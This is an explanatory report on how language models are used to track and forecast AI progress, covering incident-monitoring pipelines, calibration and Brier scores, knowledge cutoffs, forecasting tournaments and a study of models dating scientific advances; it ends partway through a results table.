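# Language models as trackers of AI progress, and their biases in judging AI and themselves

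## How language models are used to follow AI progress, and where errors can enter

Language models are computer programs trained on very large collections of text to write, summarise and answer questions. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers, public bodies and companies now use them to follow progress in AI. They use them to collect AI news, summarise research, rate how serious an event was or how much of a job an AI system did, and estimate the probability of future developments. An AI-progress tracker, or tracker, is a language model, or a set of them with search tools, that does any of this work.

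Some of these uses are already routine. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to do the sorting and summarising for its daily monitor of harm involving AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND had three models draft most of a report on when AI might match people at most economically valuable work. Companies such as FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic build AI forecasters. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from these three companies' forecasters alongside those from human experts and users of the forecasting site Metaculus.

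### The steps of tracking

A tracker first has to find its sources. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. The monitor takes in the events with tags such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition". Omissions are likely at this step because the monitor misses any incident that no newspaper covered, and the OECD accepts that it probably captures only a subset of incidents.

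The public record of AI progress has larger gaps. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, assembled a sample of 62 AI systems. Only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a "time horizon" from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes about half the time. Of the 27 closed systems, whose developers keep the trained model to themselves, 19 had no compute estimate. More searching cannot supply these missing estimates, which include those for every closed 2026 release in the sample.

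Where the material exists, using more sources seems to help. In the bot tournaments behind Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), winning bots used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others, though the winners may well have been better built in other ways.

The tracker then selects which events to record. In the OECD's pipeline, a small model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents (where harm occurred), hazards (where it plausibly could) and unrelated events. The models also classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. About 1,000 events enter the pipeline each day, and the OECD gives two different averages for the number that remain, 10 and 30. If the small model discards a real incident, the larger one never processes it. A majority vote protects against one misread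 article, but five articles that copy the same press release count as five votes.

Costa measured this kind of dependence in the sample of 71 quantitative results, 52 of which came from a single METR programme. The squared shares of all the sources sum to 0.542, and the inverse, 1.85, is how many equally large sources would produce the same concentration. A tracker could therefore cite dozens of results and still have fewer than two sources' worth of independent evidence, because a flaw in METR's tasks would affect all 52. A separate risk at this step is hype absorption, where the tracker takes on a more favourable view of AI than the evidence supports, from retrieved pages or from its training data.

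The next step is summarising, where the model can distort even a well-chosen source. Reviewers at RAND found that the models' drafts sometimes overstated how confident a source was, conflated distinct concepts, gave outdated information or cited papers that did not exist. The OECD's summaries may miss newspapers' later corrections, because a model writes each summary from three articles when the incident enters the database.

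A model then turns the summary into a rating or a probability. On the AI Incident Database's site, a model rates the severity of each incident and briefly explains the rating. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecasting example from July 2026. Its author asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system started several subagents (copies of a model working on parts of the question), cited 212 sources and returned 7% after five minutes, for $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (a person with a proven record of very accurate forecasts) said 5 to 10%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can score these forecasts until 2040, and two AI forecasters may use similar models that read the same pages.

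Errors can also enter when a test changes. METR revised its time-horizon test, and from the seven systems measured on both versions, Costa estimated that doubling a system's time horizon on the old version corresponds to multiplying it by about 2.3 on the new one. The estimate is rough because it rests on only seven systems. But a tracker that joined the two series end to end would report a speed-up at the join that came partly from the change in the test.

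A tracker should revise its assessment when news arrives, and the usual errors are revising late and losing track of dates. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, so a later article is likely to appear as a second event and inflate the count. In the Bright Line Watch comparison, Mantic's forecasts date from 16 June and the Metaculus figures from 11 August, so some of any disagreement between them may reflect news from the intervening eight weeks. AI changes fast enough for such delays to matter. While the RAND team was writing, four developers released major new models within 25 days.

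Finally, a person should review the result. The report by Sarma and colleagues went through dozens of rounds of correction, and at the end each co-author independently checked every reference. They saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in a particular direction, but they did not publish a count of the errors, and they acknowledged that different models might share blind spots. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and any error they miss gains credibility from their signature (error laundering).

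### Calibration and the Brier score

Checking a forecaster's probabilities requires comparing them with how often the events happen across many forecasts. If the forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster is overconfident if its stated probabilities of being right, or of succeeding, exceed the actual rate. Overconfidence is easy to confuse with optimism about AI, but an overconfident tracker can also underrate AI. For example, a tracker that gives each of many new capabilities a 5% chance of arriving is 95% sure each time that the capability will not arrive. If a third of them do arrive, the tracker was right only about two-thirds of the time, and it expected too little of AI.

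The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. The score for one question is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. If a tracker gives 5% to an event that then happens, its score on that question is (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1. A tracker that gives 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

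A single question can mislead, because one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen. Over twenty such questions, of which one comes true, the tracker that gave 5% scores 0.9025 once and 0.0025 nineteen times, an average of 0.0475. The tracker that gave 50% averages 0.25, which is worse, even though it scored far better on the one event that happened. More generally, if the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* can expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term comes from the event's unpredictability, which the forecaster cannot change. The first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so honest forecasts do best in the long run.

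A single miss is therefore weak evidence of bad calibration. If twenty independent events each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 64%, but the chance that four or more happen is under 2%, so four misses out of twenty would be a serious warning. Questions about AI may not be independent, however. One unexpectedly strong model can settle several of them in the same week, and the resulting cluster of misses is weaker evidence of bad calibration than the same number spread over unrelated subjects.

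Good calibration doesn't by itself make forecasts informative. A forecaster who knows that a tenth of announced milestones arrive on time can give each one a 10% chance and be perfectly calibrated without indicating which to expect. Scores are also comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions, because, as an Astral Codex Ten post points out, "85% right" means nothing until we know how hard the questions were. Even on the same questions, the Brier score separates small probabilities poorly. The post reports forecasts of 1% from FutureSearch and 2.2% from Preseen for a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down. If no treaty comes, their scores on that question will differ by less than 0.0004, even though one forecast is more than double the other.

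Developers often adjust a language model's forecast before publishing it. Metaculus found that most winning bots combine several forecasts, correct the result for past miscalibration and keep it between a set minimum and maximum. A bot's good score may reflect these adjustments as much as the model's judgment.

### Knowledge cutoffs, and why search only partly repairs them

A model's knowledge cutoff is the approximate date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a documentation page from the company that makes the Claude models, lists a "reliable" cutoff, up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. For the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that date is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of its training data at July 2025. The model has some knowledge of the five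 months in between, but Anthropic does not vouch for it. Newer models have more recent knowledge, but it still ends before their release. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, has a cutoff in June.

Search can correct out-of-date knowledge by supplying facts that the training data could not contain, but only if the tracker searches, and a tracker that already has an out-of-date answer may have no reason to. Anthropic addresses one such case with a written notice, which covers only the events that someone thought to include. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two of its own models, which it restored on 1 July. Its standing instructions to its models, quoted more fully by Willison (2026), describe these events, state that Claude knows of them "only from this notice", and direct it to check for newer information when it can search.

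A subtler problem is the outdated answer, which was correct when the training data were written but no longer is. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as heads of government, chief executives and football coaches. Even where a model was shown to be able to produce the newer name, it favoured the old one in 4 to 10% of cases. Putting a date in front of the question ("As of 2024, who is...") recovered the newer name in 61 to 81% of those cases, so adding a date is an easy precaution. But the experiment involved no searching and no facts about AI, and the models were far smaller than those used by commercial trackers, so the percentages should not be assumed to hold for AI tracking.

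Even when the tracker retrieves the right page, conflicting information it has memorised can still influence its answer. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen and Lechtenbörger (2026) trained models on text with the names of people, places and organisations removed, so that the models had fewer facts to memorise. With imperfect retrieved evidence, these models did up to 20 to 25% better than standard ones in relative terms, probably because standard models rely on memory when they would do better to rely on the evidence. Even a tracker that relies on the evidence will be out of date if the page it retrieves is a year old.

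### Three senses of self-assessment

People use "self-assessment" of language models for three different things, and the evidence for one says little about the others.

A model can judge its own abilities, for example by estimating its chance of completing a programming task. This kind of judgment is the easiest to check, because someone can run the task and compare the result with the estimate. A model can also judge its own output, such as an answer it has just written. The typical error here is self-preference, in which the model rates its own text, or text from its own model family, above equally good text from others. Detecting this requires comparing the model's ratings with those of judges who do not know who wrote each text.

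A model can also judge work done by models like it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index in which Claude rates to what extent Claude led the company's research. Checking such a rating requires an independent record of who contributed what, and outsiders seldom have one.

### Why AI is an unusual subject for a tracker

A language model that follows AI progress belongs to the class of things it is judging, unlike one that summarises research on bridges. A note by Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, is an everyday example. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and concluded, on assumptions that some colleagues at METR dispute, that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher there gets done. Claude checked the mathematics, and no second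 person did. Claude was therefore verifying a calculation about the value of tools like itself, though nothing suggests that the check failed.

The model's developer also has a stake in the answer, which could favour high or low estimates because rapid progress impresses investors but may alarm regulators. This stake also affects what outsiders can read. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access and then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to remove what "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted, but a tracker that reads the report gets those conclusions without most of the supporting evidence.

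Language models' knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly because progress is fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, from June 2026, cites METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months, down from seven. At that rate, a model whose knowledge ends in January is two doublings behind by the end of September, and will put the figure at a quarter of its true value unless it looks it up. A model that extrapolates from the old trend will still guess too low if the trend has steepened. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, dates one such change to April 2024, when growth in the best score on its index of AI capabilities sped up by 90%.

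Human forecasters have also struggled to predict the pace of AI progress, and language models learn partly from their forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had expected much too little progress, and AI researchers somewhat too little. Those who had expected slightly too much were mostly heads of AI companies. A model that draws on writing from that period may therefore underestimate progress or slightly overestimate it, depending on its sources.

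## Forecasting tournaments: AI forecasters match top humans in general, but not yet on AI

People have struggled to predict the pace of AI progress, and AI forecasters might do better. The best evidence so far comes from forecasting tournaments, which ask people and AI systems the same kinds of question and score both against what happens. By mid-2026, the strongest AI forecasters had roughly caught up with the strongest people on questions about the world in general. On questions about AI, both seem to underestimate progress, although how much depends a good deal on which forecasts are scored.

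### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) presents results from the institute's own benchmark, which has two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions by filling templates with real statistics, such as share prices, economic indicators and counts of violent events. Market questions come from public forecasting sites, including Metaculus and Polymarket, where a crowd has already put a probability on the event. Each round has 250 questions of each kind, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's public data and code. On market questions, forecasters normally see the crowd's probability (the "price") from ten days before their own forecast is due.

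The human baseline is a single round from July 2024 with 39 superforecasters. The AI systems have mostly answered later questions, which may be easier or harder, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On a market question the adjusted score is (*p* − *o*)² − (*m* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast, *m* is the market's price on the day the forecast is due and *o* is the outcome. Zero means as accurate as the market, and a negative score means more accurate. On the 57 market questions that now have answers, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173.

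The Forecasting Research Institute found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. A test for a difference in accuracy from the superforecasters gave p = 0.41 for this system and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but don't establish it.

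Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like skill. Dataset questions mostly reward looking up figures and working out base rates (how often something has happened in the past), and language models are well suited to both.

### Two objections to the parity finding

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the answer, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a human baseline frozen in July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams, which research has found do better than individuals.

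The institute had already listed the age of the baseline among its caveats and announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that repeating the last round would only produce another baseline that goes out of date. The objection has force, but the baseline is the median of many people's forecasts, which captures some of the benefit of a team, though not the discussion. A fixed baseline could also be unfair to the AI systems. Scores on market questions are relative to the market, so if markets have become more accurate since 2024, matching the superforecasters' old margin is now harder.

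The second objection concerns what a good score on market questions means when forecasters can see the price. Dominus tested the 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions and concluded that 442 had done worse than the price they were shown and that none had demonstrably beaten it. This conclusion corrects for multiple testing, because 527 tests will produce some apparent successes by luck. Without that correction, two forecasters beat the market, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). But 90 of the 527 could plausibly have a true edge of zero, and if all 90 did, chance alone would produce about two such successes. Dominus still considers these two worth reporting because others had singled them out before the analysis.

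The test is somewhat stricter than that description suggests, because the adjusted score uses the market's price on the due date. That price is ten days newer than the one forecasters saw and slightly more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843. A forecaster who copied the older price would therefore tend to lose to the market, and Cassi's system and the superforecasters might pass a test against the older price. Dominus also made a simpler comparison with the price forecasters saw, and found that 204 of 273 leaderboard entries (75%) scored no better than copying it would have.

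Having the price improves the models' scores. When the institute ran its own standard models without it, they typically scored 51.5 on the benchmark's index, where answering 50% to everything scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, and copying it would have scored 70.9. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. It also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI forecaster reported that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" and matched the market on US interest-rate decisions.

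The objection is consistent with parity, because the superforecasters saw the market prices too, and some cited them in their written reasons. The institute had reported that access to the price helps. But the objection changes what parity means on market questions, where people and AI systems both started from a good estimate and neither improved on it by much.

Dominus also found that a drop in these scores over time does not necessarily mean that forecasting has become worse. The superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. The index fell because its scaling depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is.

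### Metaculus: a human baseline that stays current

Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having a team of ten professional forecasters answer some of each season's questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. A gap at least that large would be very likely even if the two teams were equally good (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The 95% confidence interval for the bots' spring score against the professionals was −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may already have been slightly ahead.

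The best individual people still forecast better than the best bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The choice of bots also matters. A team of all 274 would have lost by about 12 points per question, so the best bots' results should not be taken as evidence that a tracker built on an ordinary bot would be as accurate.

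In August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament open to anyone, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

AI forecasters also match top humans only on ordinary questions about whether something will happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they did significantly worse on conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?) when the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year ago. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

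### The Millennium Problem forecast

Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field in which methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Alexander's example is the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In the summer of 2026, forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

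AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems within months. On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. The work took 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of a second problem, the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI.

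Nobody has yet received a prize for either. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) defends an "unhurried" evaluation because the institute's rules require a solution to be both correct and broadly accepted on the basis of human understanding. The delay affects the prize money, not whether AI solved a problem in 2026, so the 5% forecast missed.

Other forecasts of the same development look better or worse depending on their wording, so a tracker that reports them without the exact question will mislead its readers. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. In June 2026 its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035. That now looks far too late, but the question could stay open long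 after the mathematics is settled, because journals are slow and OpenAI's agents may not count as independent when several mathematicians coordinated them. Another Metaculus question, written by the user isinlor (2020), is whether AI will solve the next Millennium Problem, and it allows years for that to happen. Its forecast was 38% in November 2025.

At least one forecast was more pessimistic than the 5% one. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

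### How the choice of forecasts decides the verdict

Todd's other forecasts also mostly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026. This was higher than most of the panel expected, but AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, also well above average, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. Most of the panel expected the stricter version of METR's time horizon, which requires success 80% of the time, to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It did so in April.

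In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, and it did win gold that year.

A review by Epoch AI gives a different impression. In a survey organised by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Their median forecasts of test scores were mostly close:

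| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
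| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters underestimated revenue and the Cybench score, but overestimated public concern and, slightly, the SWE-bench Verified score. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure for revenue, which may explain part of that error. Epoch AI estimates that a current figure would have raised a typical forecast to about $19 billion at most, so most of the error would remain.

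By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts, and only one had come true, the Olympiad gold medal. The four failures were predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, be smarter than any human and join the workforce as agents, each by a date that has passed. These five results are weak evidence that AI forecasts in general are overhyped, because the Ledger records the "loudest public predictions", and bold claims with early deadlines attract the most attention.

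The Ledger's verdicts also depend on how it turns a quotation into a test. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and advised people to stop training them. The Ledger tests whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and cites a 17.3% rise in their number between 2014 and 2023. The rise is good evidence against the advice, but it doesn't show whether software had become better at reading scans. Two language models check the verdicts, so the Ledger is partly the work of trackers, and both models apply the same test. For other predictions, the verdict depends on the deadline. Todd found that developments the heads of AI companies expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18, so a ledger with strict deadlines will mark many predictions as failures even though they had the direction right.

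Forecasts of FrontierMath scores can make forecasters seem to judge AI progress well or underestimate it badly, depending on which group is assessed. AI Digest's respondents, forecasting around the start of 2025, expected a score of 40% by the end of that year and were almost exactly right. Most of Todd's panel, forecasting several months later with newer information, expected less than 32% even by the end of 2026. AI Digest found its respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

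Choosing forecasts after the outcome is known can make forecasters look either blind to AI progress or too bullish about it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 possible advances a 5% chance. About five will happen, and a list of only those five will make the forecaster seem to have underestimated progress. A list of only the bold predictions that failed will make AI look overhyped. The Olympiad and Millennium Problem forecasts are famous partly because they missed, so they are weaker evidence than forecasts chosen before anyone knew the outcome. The panel's forecasts and the AI Digest survey meet that standard better. They suggest that forecasters in general underestimated AI's performance on tests, while people who followed AI closely did much better but still missed the growth in revenue.

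Nearly all of these scored forecasts came from people. Alexander includes AI forecasters among those who underestimate AI, but tournament scores on general questions can't show by how much. Nobody seems to have scored AI forecasters on a large set of AI questions chosen in advance. The CUSP study, which the next section covers, tests part of this by asking models when advances will happen.

### Why methods that work elsewhere may fail on AI

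Good forecasters usually start from a base rate. Before September 2026, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Problems in 26 years, which gives a chance of about 4% a year that anyone solves one. Against that rate, the forecasters' 5% looks reasonable, even generous, though there is no evidence that they reached it this way. But the rate comes from a period when AI could not do research mathematics.

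Forecasters who assume that things will stay as they are also tend to have a good record, but *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI (2023)* explains how that record can mislead. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, the average wait is 50 years, and until it comes, people who said 0% have better scores than those who correctly said 2%. Even afterwards, their Brier scores barely differ. Over 50 years with one catastrophe, the correct forecaster averages 0.0196, only slightly better than the 0.0200 of the one who said 0%. The essay also suggests that forecasters may have adapted to a long period of comparative technological stagnation, in which expecting little change was usually right.

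Forecasters can also defer to a market or a crowd, which is usually sensible too. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions. Crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but had systematic errors in some high-stakes areas. On ForecastBench, half the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so the crowd is already nearly certain of the answer before an AI system makes its forecast. A question about an unprecedented AI advance may have few forecasters, as the Metaculus question with 17 did. If those forecasters share a wrong assumption, an AI system that defers to them will adopt it.

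People who predicted AI progress well often simply extended the trend line. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, credits their success to taking graphs of exponential growth seriously "even if they sound sci-fi". Todd's errors came partly from not doing so. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also failed to appreciate that, on an exponential trend, a test score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who instead adds the same two percentage points to 10% will expect 12% when the trend gives 20%.

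However, extending trends does not work for every question about AI. Nardo compared an influential set of predictions from 2021 with later events and found that the technical ones had mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly had not. Politics increasingly shapes how AI develops, so extending trends may become less useful, even though it has been the best method so far.

On balance, the evidence suggests that forecasters do tend to expect too little of AI, but that this can be corrected. Alexander reports that some experts think nothing special is wrong, and there is a reasonable case for this view. Even good forecasters miss sometimes, and many of these misses are not independent because they share one cause, the faster trend since 2024. The AI Digest survey also shows that ordinary forecasting can work on AI. The main evidence against the experts' view is that forecasters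 have repeatedly erred in the same direction. Even in the survey, AI did better than the median forecast on four of the five tests, though only narrowly on two. People who took the trend seriously also made better forecasts, and Todd's own forecasts improved after the two errors above were corrected.

### Stronger models and trends that break

More capable models may overcorrect this tendency. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested 29 language models on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop growing or fall. The first experiment used Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer players build empires. Each model received a report on a game in progress and forecast quantities such as an empire's treasury or population several turns later.

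Some questions had a yes-or-no answer. Others required five values that describe a range, from one the model thought the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below to one it thought the outcome had a 90% chance of falling below. To score the ranges, the researchers used the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most *z*, *y* is the actual outcome, and 1[*z* ≥ *y*] is 1 if *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. The formula in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. A forecast that puts substantial probability on enormous values therefore scores badly when the outcome is ordinary.

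On the yes-or-no questions, stronger models were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.45 between general capability and accuracy. On the ranges, stronger models did better at the shortest horizon (0.67) but worse at the longest (−0.42). The 95% confidence interval for that last figure runs from −0.72 to −0.02, so the game alone is modest evidence that stronger models do worse at the longest horizon.

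In a simulated epidemic, the models saw 60 steps of accelerating infections and forecast up to 210 steps ahead, a period in which a public-health measure brought infections down. The stronger models again did worse (−0.62). When the series grew in a straight line before a similar fall, the stronger models did better (0.61). The cause therefore seems to be the combination of accelerating growth and a break in the trend. The stronger models recognised the growth and raised the top of their forecast range to follow it, but hardly moved the bottom.

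A yes-or-no score can miss this. Suppose infections end at 100, and two forecasters both gave a 95% chance that they would exceed 50. Their Brier scores are identical. But if one put its 90th percentile at 200 and the other at 2,000, the first overshot by 100 and the second by 1,900.

The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation, but Merrill and colleagues chose those cases because the trend had broken. Measles is the better test, because they included every American season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate data. Stronger models predicted measles more accurately two weeks ahead (0.64) but less accurately 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no reversal.

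Naming the subject did not reliably help. Telling the models that the figures were for COVID-19 made the stronger ones more accurate again, but identifying hyperinflation figures made no difference. In one forecast for Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, giving a central estimate about seven million times too high.

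None of the data concerned AI, and the experiments mostly limited how much the models could reason before answering, although the effect was stronger in the game when they could reason more. Still, many measures of AI progress have grown exponentially, and shortages of money, power or chips could slow them. A strong model's tendency to extend the trend should help offset the usual underestimation of AI progress while the trend holds, but could produce forecasts that are far too high if it breaks. A good record on yes-or-no questions would not reveal this risk. ForecastBench has so far relied on such questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026.

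## Dating future advances: the CUSP study

In the CUSP study, published in May 2026, Wu and colleagues asked six language models to estimate when scientific advances would happen, and all six typically gave dates that were too late. If language models used to track AI progress share this tendency, they expect too little of AI. But the researchers collected almost all of the advances after they had happened, and even a perfect forecaster would look late on advances chosen this way.

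### Turning papers into questions

The study covers 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026, of which 1,141 are in AI. The natural-science events come from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The AI events are mostly popular papers, plus a few dozen records on AI tests. GPT-4o wrote up to four kinds of question from each paper's abstract, leaving out any new names that might give the answer away. Grok-3 then removed faulty questions, and 17,429 remained.

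The first kind of question asks whether an advance will happen by a certain month. One, based on a *Nature* paper, asked whether by October 2025 a thin film one micrometre thick would block about 70 decibels of electromagnetic interference. The right answer is Yes, but it changes to No in an altered version that raises the figure to 75 decibels. The second kind lists four technical approaches and asks which will succeed. The third asks the model to propose its own approach.

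The fourth kind asks for the month and year in which the advance will become public. An answer *d* months off, in either direction, scores e^(−0.1*d*), so the exact month scores 1, an error of six months 0.55 and an error of a year 0.30.

### Better at how than at whether

On events after its knowledge cutoff, GPT-5.4, the newest of the six models, picked the right approach 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It correctly judged whether an advance would happen only 49.1% of the time. Always answering No would score 57.03% on the full set, because the altered questions outnumber the real ones, and none of the six models scored that high.

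The models leaned in different directions on these questions. Llama 3.3 answered Yes for about 93% of the real advances and 91% of the altered ones, while GPT-OSS answered Yes for about 18% and 22%. GPT-5.4 leaned towards Yes, so its late dates do not reflect a general bias against predicting advances. It was also overconfident, averaging 70% confidence in answers that were right half the time. It was well calibrated on the choice of approach.

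Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on AI, with 60.2% right, but its tendency to answer No may explain this. Altered questions make up a larger share of the AI set, so always answering No would score about 64% there.

These yes-or-no results are weaker evidence of poor foresight than they appear. Telling 70 decibels from 75 requires guessing a figure in a particular paper, and few people would have thought to ask about that figure in advance. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a set of questions written from news reports. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, they judged more than 90% of the set to be too specific in this way, including a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit.

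Another problem is that the altered questions are marked No because the abstract doesn't support them, which doesn't prove that nobody achieved the result. Even when GPT-5.4 could look up the outcomes through unrestricted web search, it got only 59.9% right on a sample of 500 events. Its errors were concentrated in the altered questions. In one, it found the right paper but overlooked an added condition about particle size. The scores therefore partly reflect how carefully a model reads, and perhaps also some doubtful answers in the key.

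The models' own proposals are even less informative. GPT-5.4-mini graded them, and its scores correlated with human graders' scores at only 0.34. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but self-preference may have helped it because the judge belongs to the same model family.

### How late the dates were

The median error ranged from four months late for Llama 3.3 to 26 months late for GPT-4o. The models dated AI advances best, with an average score of 0.481, compared with 0.272 for biology and 0.198 for chemistry. If every answer in a field missed by the same amount, the scores would correspond to an error of about seven months for AI and 13 months for biology.

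The table below compares each model with a rule that assigns every event the average date of the events after that model's cutoff. The models' own scores cover the whole dataset.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Right approach chosen | Date score | Score of the constant date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 81.9% | 0.241 | 0.857 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 72.4% | 0.239 | 0.733 |
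| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 59.4% | 0.288 | 0.650 |
| GPT-OSS | June 2024 | 47.1% | 0.300 | 0.637 |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 43.4% | 0.500 | 0.578 |
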